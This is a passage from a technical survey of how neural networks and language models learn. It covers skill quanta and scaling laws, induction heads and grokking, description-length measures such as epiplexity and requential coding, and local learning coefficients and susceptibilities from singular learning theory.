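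A model need not learn skills strictly in order of usefulness. Some skills probably depend on others, and Michaud and colleagues suggest that a hierarchy may describe them better than a list. Networks can also lose what they have learned. In the name task that Dahiya and Blondin studied, Pythia's accuracy fell well below chance before it recovered. Barez and colleagues describe synthetic tasks in which a transformer first learns to use examples in its context and later relies on knowledge stored in its weights instead, while the training loss keeps falling.

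Chang and colleagues found that the loss on individual tokens rises and drops suddenly at points that are consistent across runs, so these changes are unlikely to be due to chance. This doesn't prove that learning is discrete, because the loss can drop suddenly without a sudden change inside the network.

Suppose a mechanism has two parts with strengths u and v, and how well it works depends on their product, so that the loss is (1 − uv)². Both strengths start at 0.001, and gradient descent increases them in very small steps. The loss falls from 1 to 0.98 in the first 60% of the time the strengths take to reach 0.9, then to 0.04 in the remaining 40%. The strengths grow continuously throughout, but the loss curve shows a plateau and then a drop. In this example, there is no yes-or-no answer to whether the network "has" the mechanism for much of the training.

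### Skills that wait for one another

The theory's exponent for training steps depends on the assumption that a skill one tenth as frequent takes ten times as long to learn. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, and it began to improve quickly only once the network had finished learning the other, a pattern they call the domino effect.

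To explain it, they propose a geometry model in which each skill i corresponds to a direction in weight space. The skill level sᵢ is the distance the weights have moved in that direction, and the loss is the sum of pᵢ(1 − sᵢ)² over all skills, where pᵢ is the skill's frequency. With plain gradient descent, skills in perpendicular directions do not interfere, and the time to learn a skill is roughly proportional to 1/pᵢ. Sign gradient descent instead moves every weight by a fixed amount, using only the sign of the gradient to choose the direction. Of two skills, the more frequent one then determines nearly all the signs until the network has almost learned it, and the rarer one follows after a constant delay, however rare it is. Adam, a widely used optimizer, falls between the two methods.

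A simpler domino model assumes that the network learns skills strictly one after another. If each skill also takes the same number of steps, the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the number of steps S, and the excess loss falls as S^−α instead of the quantization model's S^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 0.4, halving the excess loss takes 5.7 times as many steps under the domino model and 11.3 times as many under the quantization model. The exponent can therefore depend on the optimizer as well as on the skills' frequencies. The domino model is an idealization. When Liu and colleagues simulated the geometry model with more skills, only the first few were learned in a clear sequence, and only when the frequencies fell steeply. Otherwise the learning curves were smoother.

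### Why a power law cannot confirm quanta

The geometry model leads to a power law even though its skills improve gradually. With plain gradient descent and perpendicular directions, the unlearned part of skill i shrinks as e^(−2pᵢt), where t is the training time. At time t, the network has nearly mastered the skills with frequencies far above 1/t and has barely begun to learn those with frequencies far below it. If the frequencies follow the quantization model's power law, the boundary between these groups lies at a rank proportional to t^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls as t^(−α/(α+1)). Michaud and colleagues derived the same exponent for skills that a network either has or lacks.

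Other theories don't need a list of skills. In one, the data lies on a smooth, low-dimensional surface, and a larger network approximates the function on that surface more finely, so the exponent depends on the number of dimensions. Cagnetta and colleagues derived their power law from how correlations in text weaken with distance. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* connects the smooth and discrete explanations using percolation theory, the branch of physics that studies how randomly linked points form clusters. In its model, a dataset is either one dominant low-dimensional surface or many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law. Both cases produce power laws in the loss, so a fitted curve doesn't show which kind of data a network has learned from.

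A more demanding test would measure the exponents for model size and data separately and check whether the data exponent is α/(α+1) when the model-size exponent is α. This is difficult in practice because both estimates depend on the fitted floor, which is fragile.

### Quanta when data is limited

The theory has been more successful at predicting how model size and data interact. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters repeatedly on the same 100 to 400 million tokens. Increasing the data from 100 to 400 million tokens lowered the loss more for larger models, whereas the Chinchilla formula predicts the same reduction at every model size. The quantization model can explain this result, because a small network lacks the capacity for many of the quanta it could otherwise learn from extra data.

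The team compared several formulas. The one based on quanta is

L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α,

where U is the number of unique tokens. The expression in brackets is inversely proportional to the number of quanta the network learns, which both parameters and data limit. SoftQ, the team's own version, adds a constant that controls how sharply one limit gives way to the other. The table gives each formula's typical error in nats.

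| Formula | Fitted constants | All 20 combinations of size and data | Predicting the 400-million-token results | Another group's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The quanta formula fits better than Chinchilla's with one fewer constant, which counts in its favour. But the results support the interaction between parameters and training data, which doesn't require discrete skills. The same formula would follow if n measured a continuous capacity that both resources limit. Xu and colleagues note that a separate theory, expressivity-aware scaling laws, leads to the same behaviour when either resource is unlimited. Their best fit also needed SoftQ's extra constant, which they did not derive from the quantization model. The largest dataset was tiny by current standards, so it is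 unclear whether the formula holds at larger scales.

### Induction heads

Loss curves fit several theories equally well, so watching particular mechanisms form gives stronger evidence. The best-known case is the induction head. According to Barez and colleagues' summary, Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that induction heads appeared in a narrow window, about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. Before this window, seeing a pattern once did not help the models continue it when it came up again.

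The average loss changed only slightly during this window, with a small bump in the curve, but a measure of in-context learning improved sharply while the heads formed. In-context learning here means the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. Olsson and colleagues measured it by subtracting the loss at the 50th token of a text from the loss at the 500th. For example, if the loss is 3.2 nats at the 50th token and 2.8 at the 500th, the score is −0.4. The subtraction removes much of what affects both losses, such as general knowledge of the language.

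Olsson and colleagues tested whether the heads caused the improvement by changing how the heads could form. Timing alone could not establish this, and ablating the heads in a finished model can show only that the model relies on them. An induction head normally needs a head in an earlier layer to mark each position with the token before it. The researchers built this step into the attention calculation, so that a single layer was enough. One-layer models, which otherwise never show the improvement, then showed it, and deeper models showed it earlier. This is good causal evidence for small models, although the change might also have made other mechanisms easier to learn.

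For larger models with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning. More recently, Barez and colleagues reported that some induction heads later turn into heads that represent the task shown by examples, and that these heads come to dominate when a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. A head's role early in training may therefore differ from its role in the finished model.

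The transition may also be less abrupt inside the network than it appears from outside. In controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues (2024), many heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour. Their contributions largely added up, and together they produced the sharp change in the network's performance. So even the clearest transition in language-model training may not consist of the network learning a single indivisible module.

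### Grokking

Mechanism and loss changed together in the induction-head transition, but they do not in grokking. For example, a network trained on modular addition can quickly reach a low training loss while performing near chance on pairs of numbers it has not seen. Its accuracy on new pairs rises sharply much later, after a long period in which the training loss barely changes.

Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that the finished networks added the numbers using trigonometric identities. Once they knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present at earlier checkpoints. According to Barez and colleagues, this general algorithm grew gradually during the plateau, while the network still relied on memorized answers. Test accuracy jumped when the general algorithm became dominant, and training then removed the components that stored the memorized answers.

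The training loss could hardly have shown this. If memorization already gives every training answer a probability of 0.999, the average loss is about 0.001 nats, and no new algorithm can lower it by more than that. The general algorithm may replace memorization because of weight decay. One explanation of grokking is that the general algorithm needs smaller weights than memorization does, so weight decay continues to favor it after the training loss has stopped falling.

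Language models usually see most of their training text only once, so their training loss measures predictions on new text, and memorized answers cannot keep it low as they can when the same examples are repeated. Barez and colleagues caution that no one has shown that the quantitative results on grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining. Training repeatedly on a small dataset is closer to the grokking setup. When Xu and colleagues did this with a model of 257 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens, much stronger weight decay reduced the loss on new text from 3.88 to 3.42 nats. They did not examine whether the model had changed from memorization to a more general mechanism.

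### Mechanisms that form during a plateau

A mechanism can also form before it lowers the loss on new text. Zucchet and colleagues (2025), cited by Barez and colleagues, studied how transformers learn facts about individual entities. The networks' performance plateaued for a long time while attention circuits for recalling facts formed, and then improved rapidly. The length of the plateau depended on how often the different entities appeared in the data.

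Chen and colleagues (2024) observed a different sequence in models that predict masked words. Attention patterns that followed sentence structure emerged during a sharp drop in the loss, and accuracy on a test of grammar improved only afterwards. Suppressing these patterns delayed the improvement.

The order in which abilities appear can also show that what looks like one skill uses several mechanisms. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a small transformer on interleaved sequences of vectors. Each sequence had its own fixed orthogonal matrix, which turned every vector into the next, and a label marked the start of each segment. When a label reappeared, the network had to resume the corresponding sequence where it had stopped.

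To predict the first vector after the label, the network had to look up which sequence the label stood for. From the second vector on, it could identify the sequence from the previous vector, without using the label. The network learned to continue a resumed sequence much earlier than it learned to restart one. The researchers then removed connections between components to test which ones each prediction needed, and found that the two predictions used entirely separate circuits. This network was trained with squared error, so the results apply to cross-entropy loss only by analogy.

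The order is compatible with the quantization model. Continuing a sequence helps at every later position in the segment, while reading the label helps only at the first, so continuation may lower the average loss more. But if recall were one skill, we would expect only one transition. Daniels and colleagues found a similar gap in OLMo on a translation task, where checkpoints could continue a translation correctly before they could reliably produce its first token.

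### Finding transitions in a smooth loss curve

Olsson and colleagues knew which ability to measure, but most transitions may be too small to see in the average loss and may affect abilities that nobody has thought to test. Tests of particular abilities can find such changes, but they can also make gradual learning look sudden. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a test counts it as correct only if all ten are right. If the model's probability of getting each token right gradually rises from 0.7 to 0.9, its chance of a correct answer rises from 3% to 35%, while the loss per token falls gradually from 0.36 to 0.11 nats. This effect explains some reports of sudden new abilities, though Barez and colleagues point out that researchers have also seen sharp changes in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations.

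To find transitions in training, Hu and colleagues (2023) recorded a set of measurements throughout and fitted a hidden Markov model to them. Each hidden state corresponded to a phase of training, so a change of state marks a possible transition. Measures taken from nearby weights can also indicate these phases.

Barez and colleagues describe a more detailed method, POLCA, developed by Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026). It follows the loss on individual examples and splits each change by the directions in which the weights moved. It then groups examples whose losses changed in similar ways. The groups corresponded to concepts that the network learned abruptly at identifiable times, although the average loss did nothing unusual at those times. Splitting the changes by direction may help with polygenic tokens, because an example that benefits from two concepts can show a separate drop in loss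 for each.

These results support the idea that a smooth loss curve can hide many distinct episodes of learning. They are weaker evidence about mechanisms, because examples can improve together when several components change at once, and one component can help with several concepts. To connect a hidden transition with a mechanism, researchers would have to intervene on the components that changed at that time, as Dahiya and Blondin did when they transplanted a mature attention head into an earlier checkpoint.

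## How much information the weights hold, estimated from the loss curve

When a network trains on fair coin flips, its loss stays at about 0.693 nats per flip from the first step to the last, because there is nothing to learn. A network that learns to predict English one character at a time, from an alphabet of 96 symbols, starts near log 96, or 4.56 nats per character, and a very good one ends at about 0.7. The final losses are nearly equal, so only the earlier part of the loss curve shows that the second network learned a great deal while the first learned nothing. Researchers have tried to estimate from this difference how much information training put into the weights.

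### Describing the model, then the data

Suppose a sender wants to transmit the results of a million flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. At one bit per flip, this takes a million bits. If the sender first states the coin's bias, which takes about 10 bits, a code that exploits the bias needs only about 469,000 bits for the flips. The sender could also use a "model" that simply lists every flip. The flips would then need no further bits, but the model itself would take a million. The total,

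description length = L(H) + log₂ 1/P(x|H),

is smallest for the model that states the bias. Here L(H) is the number of bits that describe the model H. The second term is the number of bits the data x takes once the receiver has the model, which equals the model's total loss on x, measured in bits.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use this two-part description to define how much structure an observer with limited computing time can find in data. They consider all programs that can assign probabilities to possible datasets, and generate samples, within a time limit T. Let P* be the program that minimizes |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)], where |P| is the program's length in bits, X is the whole dataset and E is the expected value. Then

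epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

For the coin, the epiplexity is the length of a short program that contains the bias, and the time-bounded entropy is about 469,000 bits.

The time limit matters for data such as the output of a cryptographic pseudorandom generator, which expands a short random seed into a long string. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed and then describe the string by its seed alone, but the string looks random to any fast program. Finzi and colleagues prove that the string's time-bounded entropy is close to its full length, while its epiplexity hardly exceeds a constant.

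### Sending a network by way of its training data

A trained network is also a program, but a list of its weights can be a very wasteful description. A network with a billion parameters that has trained on only a few sentences has learned very little, yet its list of weights is as long as ever. Prequential coding describes the training instead:

1. The sender and the receiver start with identical copies of an untrained network and agree on the training procedure, including its random choices.
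2. The sender encodes the first batch of data using the network's probabilities. The number of bits is the network's total loss on that batch.
3. The receiver decodes the batch, and both sides train their copies on it, so the copies remain identical.
4. They do the same with the next batch, which usually takes fewer bits because the network has improved.

At the end, the receiver has the data and the trained network, though the sender never transmitted any weights. The total code length is the area under the loss curve, which is the sum of each batch's loss just before the network trained on it. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) reports that such a code compresses the labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to 4.10 kilobits, about 2% of their uncompressed size.

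The code describes the network and the data together. A receiver who already had the final network would need only as many bits for the data as that network's loss on it. Subtracting this leaves an estimate for the network alone:

|P| ≈ sum over batches of (loss just before training on the batch − final network's loss on the batch).

The result is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) makes the same subtraction. The calculation doesn't require knowing the loss floor, because both code lengths include the entropy of the data, which cancels. Every training step has to use new data, since the network may have memorized a batch it has already seen.

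One can also compute the area by adding up the contribution of each drop in the loss. If the loss falls by δ nats after t tokens, each of those tokens had δ extra nats of loss, so the drop contributes δ × t nats. A fall of 5 nats after 10 million tokens adds 50 million nats to the estimate, while a fall of 0.05 nats after 5 billion tokens adds 250 million. Small improvements late in training can therefore account for most of the area.

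### Two runs with the same final loss

Suppose a model's excess loss falls as the number of training tokens to the power −0.3 and ends at 0.3 nats after 10 billion tokens. Its average over the whole run is 0.3/0.7, or 0.429 nats, which is 0.129 nats above the final value. The area is

10 billion × 0.3 × 0.3/0.7 ≈ 1.3 billion nats,

or about 1.9 billion bits, roughly 230 megabytes.

A second model trains on different data with the same loss floor. Its excess loss falls to 0.3 nats after 1 billion tokens, along a curve of the same shape, and stays there for the remaining 9 billion. The area between this curve and the final loss is 0.13 billion nats, or 0.19 billion bits. The two models have the same final loss, but by this estimate the second absorbed a tenth as much information.

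If both runs used the same data, however, a larger area might only mean that one of them trained inefficiently. A learning rate that is too low delays every drop in the loss, which enlarges the area even if the network eventually learns the same things. The area measured from a single run can therefore include this inefficiency. Epiplexity excludes it because it is defined using the shortest total description, so Finzi and colleagues search over model sizes, amounts of data and training settings for the best combination within each compute budget.

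### Why the area is only an estimate

Finzi and colleagues give two reasons why the subtraction is not rigorous. First, each code may be longer than necessary, so the difference could be too large or too small. For example, if the code for the network and data together takes 100 bits and the code for the data given the network takes 70, the estimate for the network is 30 bits. But if the shortest possible codes take 95 and 50 bits, the network really needs 45.

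The second reason is that the subtraction relies on a theorem about shortest programs that doesn't limit their running time. Under this theorem, the information in two objects equals the information in the first plus the information in the second given the first. This implies that a short program for the network exists, but not that it runs within the time limit, and epiplexity counts only programs that do.

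*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (October 2026) supports part of the intuition by proving that prequential regret, the extra length of the prequential code compared with what a trained model would need, is an upper bound on a description length for the weights. But this description length is relative to the distribution of weights that the training algorithm produces for the given inputs, while epiplexity is the length of a program with a time limit. The theorem therefore does not make the area a rigorous estimate of epiplexity.

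### Requential coding

A stricter method, requential coding, avoids the subtraction. The sender and receiver again hold identical copies of an untrained network, the student. The sender also has a teacher, usually a second network training on real data. Using a shared random seed, both sides generate the same numbered list of texts from the student. The sender picks one by a rule that makes the chosen texts follow the teacher's distribution, and sends only its number. Both sides then train the student on that text and repeat the process with a new list. Each message takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits, so the description length of the final student is roughly the sum of these divergences over training.

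For example, suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives each 0.5. Encoding a particular token with the student's probabilities takes 1 bit, but conveying a random draw from the teacher's distribution takes only about 0.53. Once the student has learned the teacher's probabilities, a particular token still takes 0.47 bits on average, while a random draw takes almost none. The code saves the difference because it doesn't matter which of the teacher's likely texts the student trains on. (Each message also has a small overhead, which is negligible for large batches.)

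Picking the texts this way would take far too long, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the divergence. Researchers can find the length of the code without doing this, by training the student on samples from the teacher and adding up the divergences.

The area under the loss curve approximates the requential length for a teacher that is fully trained from the start. A teacher that stays only slightly ahead of the student gives a shorter code, so the area is typically several times larger than the requential length. Finzi and colleagues still found that the two estimates were well correlated across their datasets. Requential coding should be less sensitive to plateaus. While neither the teacher nor the student is improving, the divergence between them can stay small, but the plateau adds to the area if the loss falls later.

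In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) tested the method on text and image models with 100 million parameters, trained on 2 billion tokens. It used one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token than prequential coding, and its total code length was less than 4 bits per parameter. The full prequential code was longer than simply storing each weight in 32 bits.

They also compared models at equal loss. Across two orders of magnitude in size, larger models needed fewer bits to reach the smallest model's final loss. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, also needed fewer bits as they gained members. Models with the same loss can therefore have different description lengths, and the model with more parameters can have the shorter one. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of this advantage to the extra computation the receiver uses to decode larger student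 models, so it may not reflect only what the networks learned.

The code describes the student, which imitates the teacher's outputs but could use different mechanisms from the teacher's. Producing the code also requires a special training run, whereas researchers estimate the local learning coefficient from the weights of a trained network.

### Structure in text and images

Data can be hard to predict and still contain little structure. Finzi and colleagues compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images. Text had the most epiplexity. The images had the most total information but the least epiplexity, because over 99% of their information was unpredictable pixel detail.

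They also extended the area estimate to larger datasets using published scaling laws. If the part of the loss that depends on data is (D₀/D)^β, where D₀ is a fitted constant, and computing power is unlimited, the estimate for a dataset of D tokens is

S = β/(1−β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β) nats.

With the constants they use for text, β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion, a trillion tokens contain about 90 billion bits of structure, or 11 gigabytes. This is only about 3% of the total description length, and the rest is time-bounded entropy. The constants for images of 32 by 32 pixels give about 5 billion bits of structure. These figures are rough at best because they come from extrapolating fitted curves a long way.

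### The same chess games in two orders

A chess experiment separates loss from estimated structure more cleanly because its two datasets contain the same games. One dataset lists each game's moves followed by the final board position, and the other puts the board first. Either format can be converted into the other without losing information, so both have the same loss floor. But it is easy to work out the final board from the moves, and much harder to predict the moves from the board.

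Finzi and colleagues trained transformers with 1 million to 160 million parameters on about 5 billion tokens in each format. With enough compute, the board-first format led to a higher loss and a higher estimated epiplexity. With little compute, the two formats gave similar results, perhaps because the models had learned only surface statistics that both formats share.

The team then fine-tuned models with 10 million parameters on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. One was to find the best moves in puzzles with a difficulty rating above 2,000. The other was to sort positions into nine classes by which side a chess engine favoured and by how much. The two pretrained models were about equally accurate on the puzzles, but the board-first model was clearly more accurate on the evaluation task, despite its higher pretraining loss.

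Finzi and colleagues suggest that predicting moves from the final board forced the model to develop a richer representation of the position. The format of the evaluation task could also explain the better transfer. Each example is a board followed by the answer, much like a board-first game, while the other model had seen boards only at the end of games, with nothing more about the game to predict. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the amount of structure caused the better transfer. Probing both models for their representations of the board would test this more directly.

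A result on language models is similarly ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 125 billion tokens of the Pile, favouring the parts of the data on which the loss was falling fastest. These models did better on seven downstream tasks and two other text collections than models trained on the ordinary mixture. Finzi and colleagues calculated that they also had a larger area under the loss curve. But favouring data on which the loss is falling fastest tends to enlarge that area, whether or not the larger area is why the models did better.

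### An amount of information, whatever its content

In one experiment, the estimate did rise with the number of strategies a network needed. Finzi and colleagues generated sequences from random processes with eight symbols. Before each sequence, they gave the network a table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another, but left out the entries for some symbols. The network could read the listed probabilities but had to infer the missing ones from the sequence. Its final loss matched the theoretical value for doing both. Estimated epiplexity was higher with a partial table than with a complete table or no table, when one strategy was enough.

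The epiplexity estimate alone would not have shown which strategies the network used. A million ten-digit phone numbers contain about 33 million bits, and a network that learned them from repeated mentions could have the same description length as one that learned a large set of grammatical rules. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) includes a similar caution about its own measure of absorbed information, which describes how well a model compresses data, not what its representations contain.

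A better algorithm can even be shorter. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict a row of binary cells after 64 steps of a simple rule, under which each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The epiplexity estimate for networks that predicted the final row directly rose with the compute budget. Above a certain budget, networks that wrote out intermediate states gave a shorter total description than the direct networks, and the epiplexity estimate dropped abruptly. The networks that wrote out intermediate states had probably learned to apply the rule repeatedly, while the others relied on a larger collection of approximate patterns.

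The estimates also include information that the network has since lost. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the requential code only gets longer during training, even when the student forgets something it learned. After grokking, for example, the code would still include the bits that conveyed the memorized answers. Its length is therefore an upper limit on the information in the student's final weights, which may hold much less.

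## How complex a solution is, measured from nearby weights

A requential code includes information that the network has since forgotten. Singular learning theory gives a measure of complexity that depends only on the final weights and the data. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions, as they do in neural networks.

Individual weights are hard to interpret because one can scale some up and others down without changing the network's output. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, therefore propose studying the whole set of nearby weights that have almost the same loss. Wang and Murfet work from the hypothesis that the shape of this set reflects the network's mechanisms, because some weight changes have no effect and others can be offset by changes elsewhere. If they are right, the way the loss rises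 around each network's weights could reveal a difference between two networks with equal loss.

### The volume of nearly equivalent weights

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives an example with two weights, where changing them by u and v raises the loss by K = (u + v)². Changes that cancel, such as u = 0.3 and v = −0.3, leave the loss unchanged.

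Suppose u and v can each lie between −1 and 1. The rise is below 0.0001 when u + v is between −0.01 and 0.01, a strip that covers about 1% of the square. For a rise below 0.000001, the strip is ten times narrower. Dividing the permitted rise, ε, by 100 thus divides the area by 10, so the area is proportional to ε^(1/2). The exponent is the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ. In general, for small ε,

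volume of weights with K < ε ≈ c × ε^λ × (log(1/ε))^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that is usually less important. Wang and Murfet describe λ as the number of bits needed to specify weights whose remaining error is half as large. The table compares four ways in which the loss of a two-weight model can rise.

| Rise in loss | Weights with a rise below ε | LLC |
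|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | A disc with area πε | 1 |
| (u + v)² | A strip with width proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| u⁴ | A strip with width proportional to ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| u²v² | A region around both axes | 1/2, with m = 2 |

If the data fix all d weights of a model independently, as in the first row, the LLC is d/2. It is smaller whenever the weights can be changed without affecting the loss. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) cites a proof that smooth, invertible changes of coordinates do not alter the LLC, so scaling some weights up and others down to compensate does not change it.

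The last row can arise when two components back each other up. In another example from Ji and colleagues, components with strengths a and b produce the output a + b − ab. When both strengths are 1, the output is 1. Removing either component leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. If the strengths change from 1 by u and v, the output changes by −uv, and the squared error is u²v². All the second derivatives of this error are zero at the starting point, so the curvature there doesn't show that the weights matter. The LLC is 1/2, so in principle it can detect structure that curvature misses.

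### Complexity against loss

The LLC matters in the theory because it affects which solutions a Bayesian learner prefers. The learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all possible weights. It multiplies the prior probability of each setting of the weights by the probability that setting gives the data, then rescales the results to get the posterior.

Weights with an average loss L on n samples give the data a probability of e^(−nL). Around a given solution, the weights that contribute most to the posterior are those whose loss is within about 1/n of the solution's, and their volume is roughly proportional to n^(−λ). The total for the region is therefore about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is the free energy:

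F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) states Watanabe's theorem precisely, including the smaller terms omitted here. The formula resembles a two-part description length, with nL nats for the data and λ log n nats for the weights.

Suppose solution A has an LLC lower by 50 than solution B, but a loss higher by 0.001 nats. With 100,000 samples, A's higher loss adds 100 nats to its free energy relative to B's, while its lower LLC subtracts 50 × log 100,000, or 576 nats, so the posterior favours A. The two amounts are equal at about 670,000 samples. With 10 million samples, the higher loss adds 10,000 nats and the lower LLC subtracts only 806, so the posterior overwhelmingly favours B. If the losses are exactly equal, the posterior favours the solution with the lower LLC however many samples there are,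 which is called internal model selection.

Language models with matched losses may not count as equal in this sense. In an earlier example, the difference in loss between two runs of the same setup had a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats per token. Over 10 billion tokens, treated as independent samples, a difference of that size adds up to 36 million nats. The models' LLCs would have to differ by about 1.6 million to offset it.

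The theory also connects the LLC to the loss on new data. If a model can represent the true distribution exactly, a Bayesian learner that averages its predictions over the posterior has an expected excess loss of about λ/n. For an LLC of 1,000 and a million samples, this is 0.001 nats. But ordinary training produces a single setting of the weights, not an average over the posterior.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

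Computing the volume directly is impractical for a large network. Researchers instead sample weights near the trained ones, w\*, and measure the average rise in loss. They draw each setting w with a probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²),

and estimate the LLC as

nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w\*).

A larger β makes low-loss weights more likely, and a larger γ keeps the samples closer to w\*.

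Consider a single direction in which the loss rises as μu²/2, where μ is the curvature. If γ is zero, the average rise is 1/(2nβ), whatever the value of μ. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, the correct contribution of one constrained direction. With γ above zero, the contribution is

½ × nβμ/(nβμ + γ).

For nβ = 1,000 and γ = 100, a direction with a curvature of 10 contributes 0.495 to the estimate, one with 0.1 contributes 0.25, and one with 0.001 contributes 0.005. Raising nβ to 100,000 increases the last contribution to 0.25. The estimate therefore depends on the sampling settings, although the LLC itself does not.

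The usual sampling method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), takes many small steps starting from the trained weights. Each step combines a move that lowers the loss on a batch of data, a slight pull back towards w\*, and random noise. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a version with adaptive step sizes for transformers. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) warns that nothing guarantees that the sampler converges, and that tuning it can take a lot of work when the true LLC is unknown.

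The estimate can be negative, which is impossible for the LLC itself. This happens if the trained weights are not at a minimum and the sampler finds weights with a lower loss. Ji and colleagues had this problem when they tested SGLD on the full model and five components of Pythia-1B at four checkpoints. With standard settings and the smaller of two step sizes, at least 21 of the 24 estimates were negative because the sampler had in effect fine-tuned the model on the test data.

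The samples had also moved far from the trained model. Noise with a step size of 10⁻⁵ shifts each weight by about 0.04 over 160 steps, roughly three times the size of a typical weight in these matrices. No sampling run ended in the region where the model's predictions were nearly unchanged. Keeping the samples there would have required a pull towards the trained weights about 7,000 times the standard strength, and at that strength the loss hardly influences the samples. These failures make it risky to assume that an SGLD estimate from a large model describes the model's immediate neighbourhood, but they don't show that SGLD fails in much smaller networks.

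### Stages, heads and individual tokens

Most of the evidence that the LLC reflects internal structure comes from small transformers. Ji and colleagues cite two studies. In Hoogland and colleagues (2025), changes in the LLC marked stages of learning. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) estimated a separate LLC for each attention head by varying only that head's weights. These estimates distinguished heads with different roles in models whose mechanisms were already known.

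A researcher can use a change in the LLC to decide when to look for a new mechanism, but not to identify the mechanism. Recording how the loss on individual examples responds to weight changes gives more detail. If the network uses the same weights to predict two examples, random changes to those weights will tend to make the two losses rise and fall together. If it uses a separate set of weights for each example, and the random changes to the two sets are independent, the losses will be uncorrelated.

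Adam and colleagues measured these correlations in a two-layer transformer trained on addition and division modulo 97. They gave each task its own vocabulary to encourage separate mechanisms. Correlations between examples from different tasks were close to zero, and grouping examples with correlated losses separated the tasks. Divisions of zero, which always give zero, formed a small group of their own. The result fits the theory, but the researchers acknowledge they did not understand the network well enough to confirm that the two tasks used separate mechanisms.

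Susceptibilities extend this approach to pairs of components and tokens. Baker and colleagues (2025) introduced them to measure how a small change in the training data would affect a component's freedom to vary. Let φ be the rise in average loss when only one head's weights vary, L the average loss, and ℓ the loss on a particular token in its context. Giving that token a small extra weight h in the data changes the loss from L to L + h(ℓ − L). The average of φ over the sampled weights then changes at a rate of −nβ × Cov(φ, ℓ − L). Dividing by nβ gives the susceptibility:

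χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L).

Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of changing the data without training another model. Calculating χ for every head and many tokens gives a table whose main patterns pair groups of heads with groups of tokens. In a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters, the second-largest pattern separated the induction circuit from the other heads. It also separated tokens that completed a repeated sequence from other tokens. Some of the structure found using χ also matches results from a quite different method, the sparse autoencoder, which is a network that breaks activations down into directions, only a few of which are active at once. According to Wang and Murfet, about half of the groups of tokens that researchers found using χ in Pythia-14M matched features that a sparse autoencoder had found in Pythia-70M.

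### Changing the data to change the mechanism

If susceptibilities predict how data affects structure, researchers can also use them in reverse, starting from the structure they want and working out how to change the data. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. When a vector dh describes small changes to the weights of the training examples, the predicted change in the measured structure is

dμ = χ dh,

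where χ is now the whole table. The smallest change in the data that produces a desired dμ, or comes as close as possible, is dh = χ⁺dμ, where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ.

They first tested this by trying to speed up or delay the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model. They multiplied the loss on the tokens most strongly associated with the circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models with each multiplier. With a multiplier of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With 2 or 4, they formed earlier than in the unchanged models. Models with a multiplier of 4 often had three induction heads, while the unchanged models had one or sometimes two. Suppressing the circuit also changed how the heads responded to some other tokens, such as numbers and word endings.

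This is good evidence that the method found data that matters for the circuit. It is weaker evidence that susceptibilities were needed to find it, because a simple search for repeated sequences would probably have found many of the same tokens. Removing the loss on those tokens also removes most of the benefit of an induction head, so even without singular learning theory we would expect the circuit to weaken.

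The second experiment, a more demanding test, used the bracket task, in which a network can fit the training data either by counting brackets or by checking their nesting. Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibilities of 30 trained networks to find strings that should raise the LLC of one solution more than the other. Under simplifying assumptions, the best weight for each string is proportional to the difference between its susceptibilities for the two solutions.

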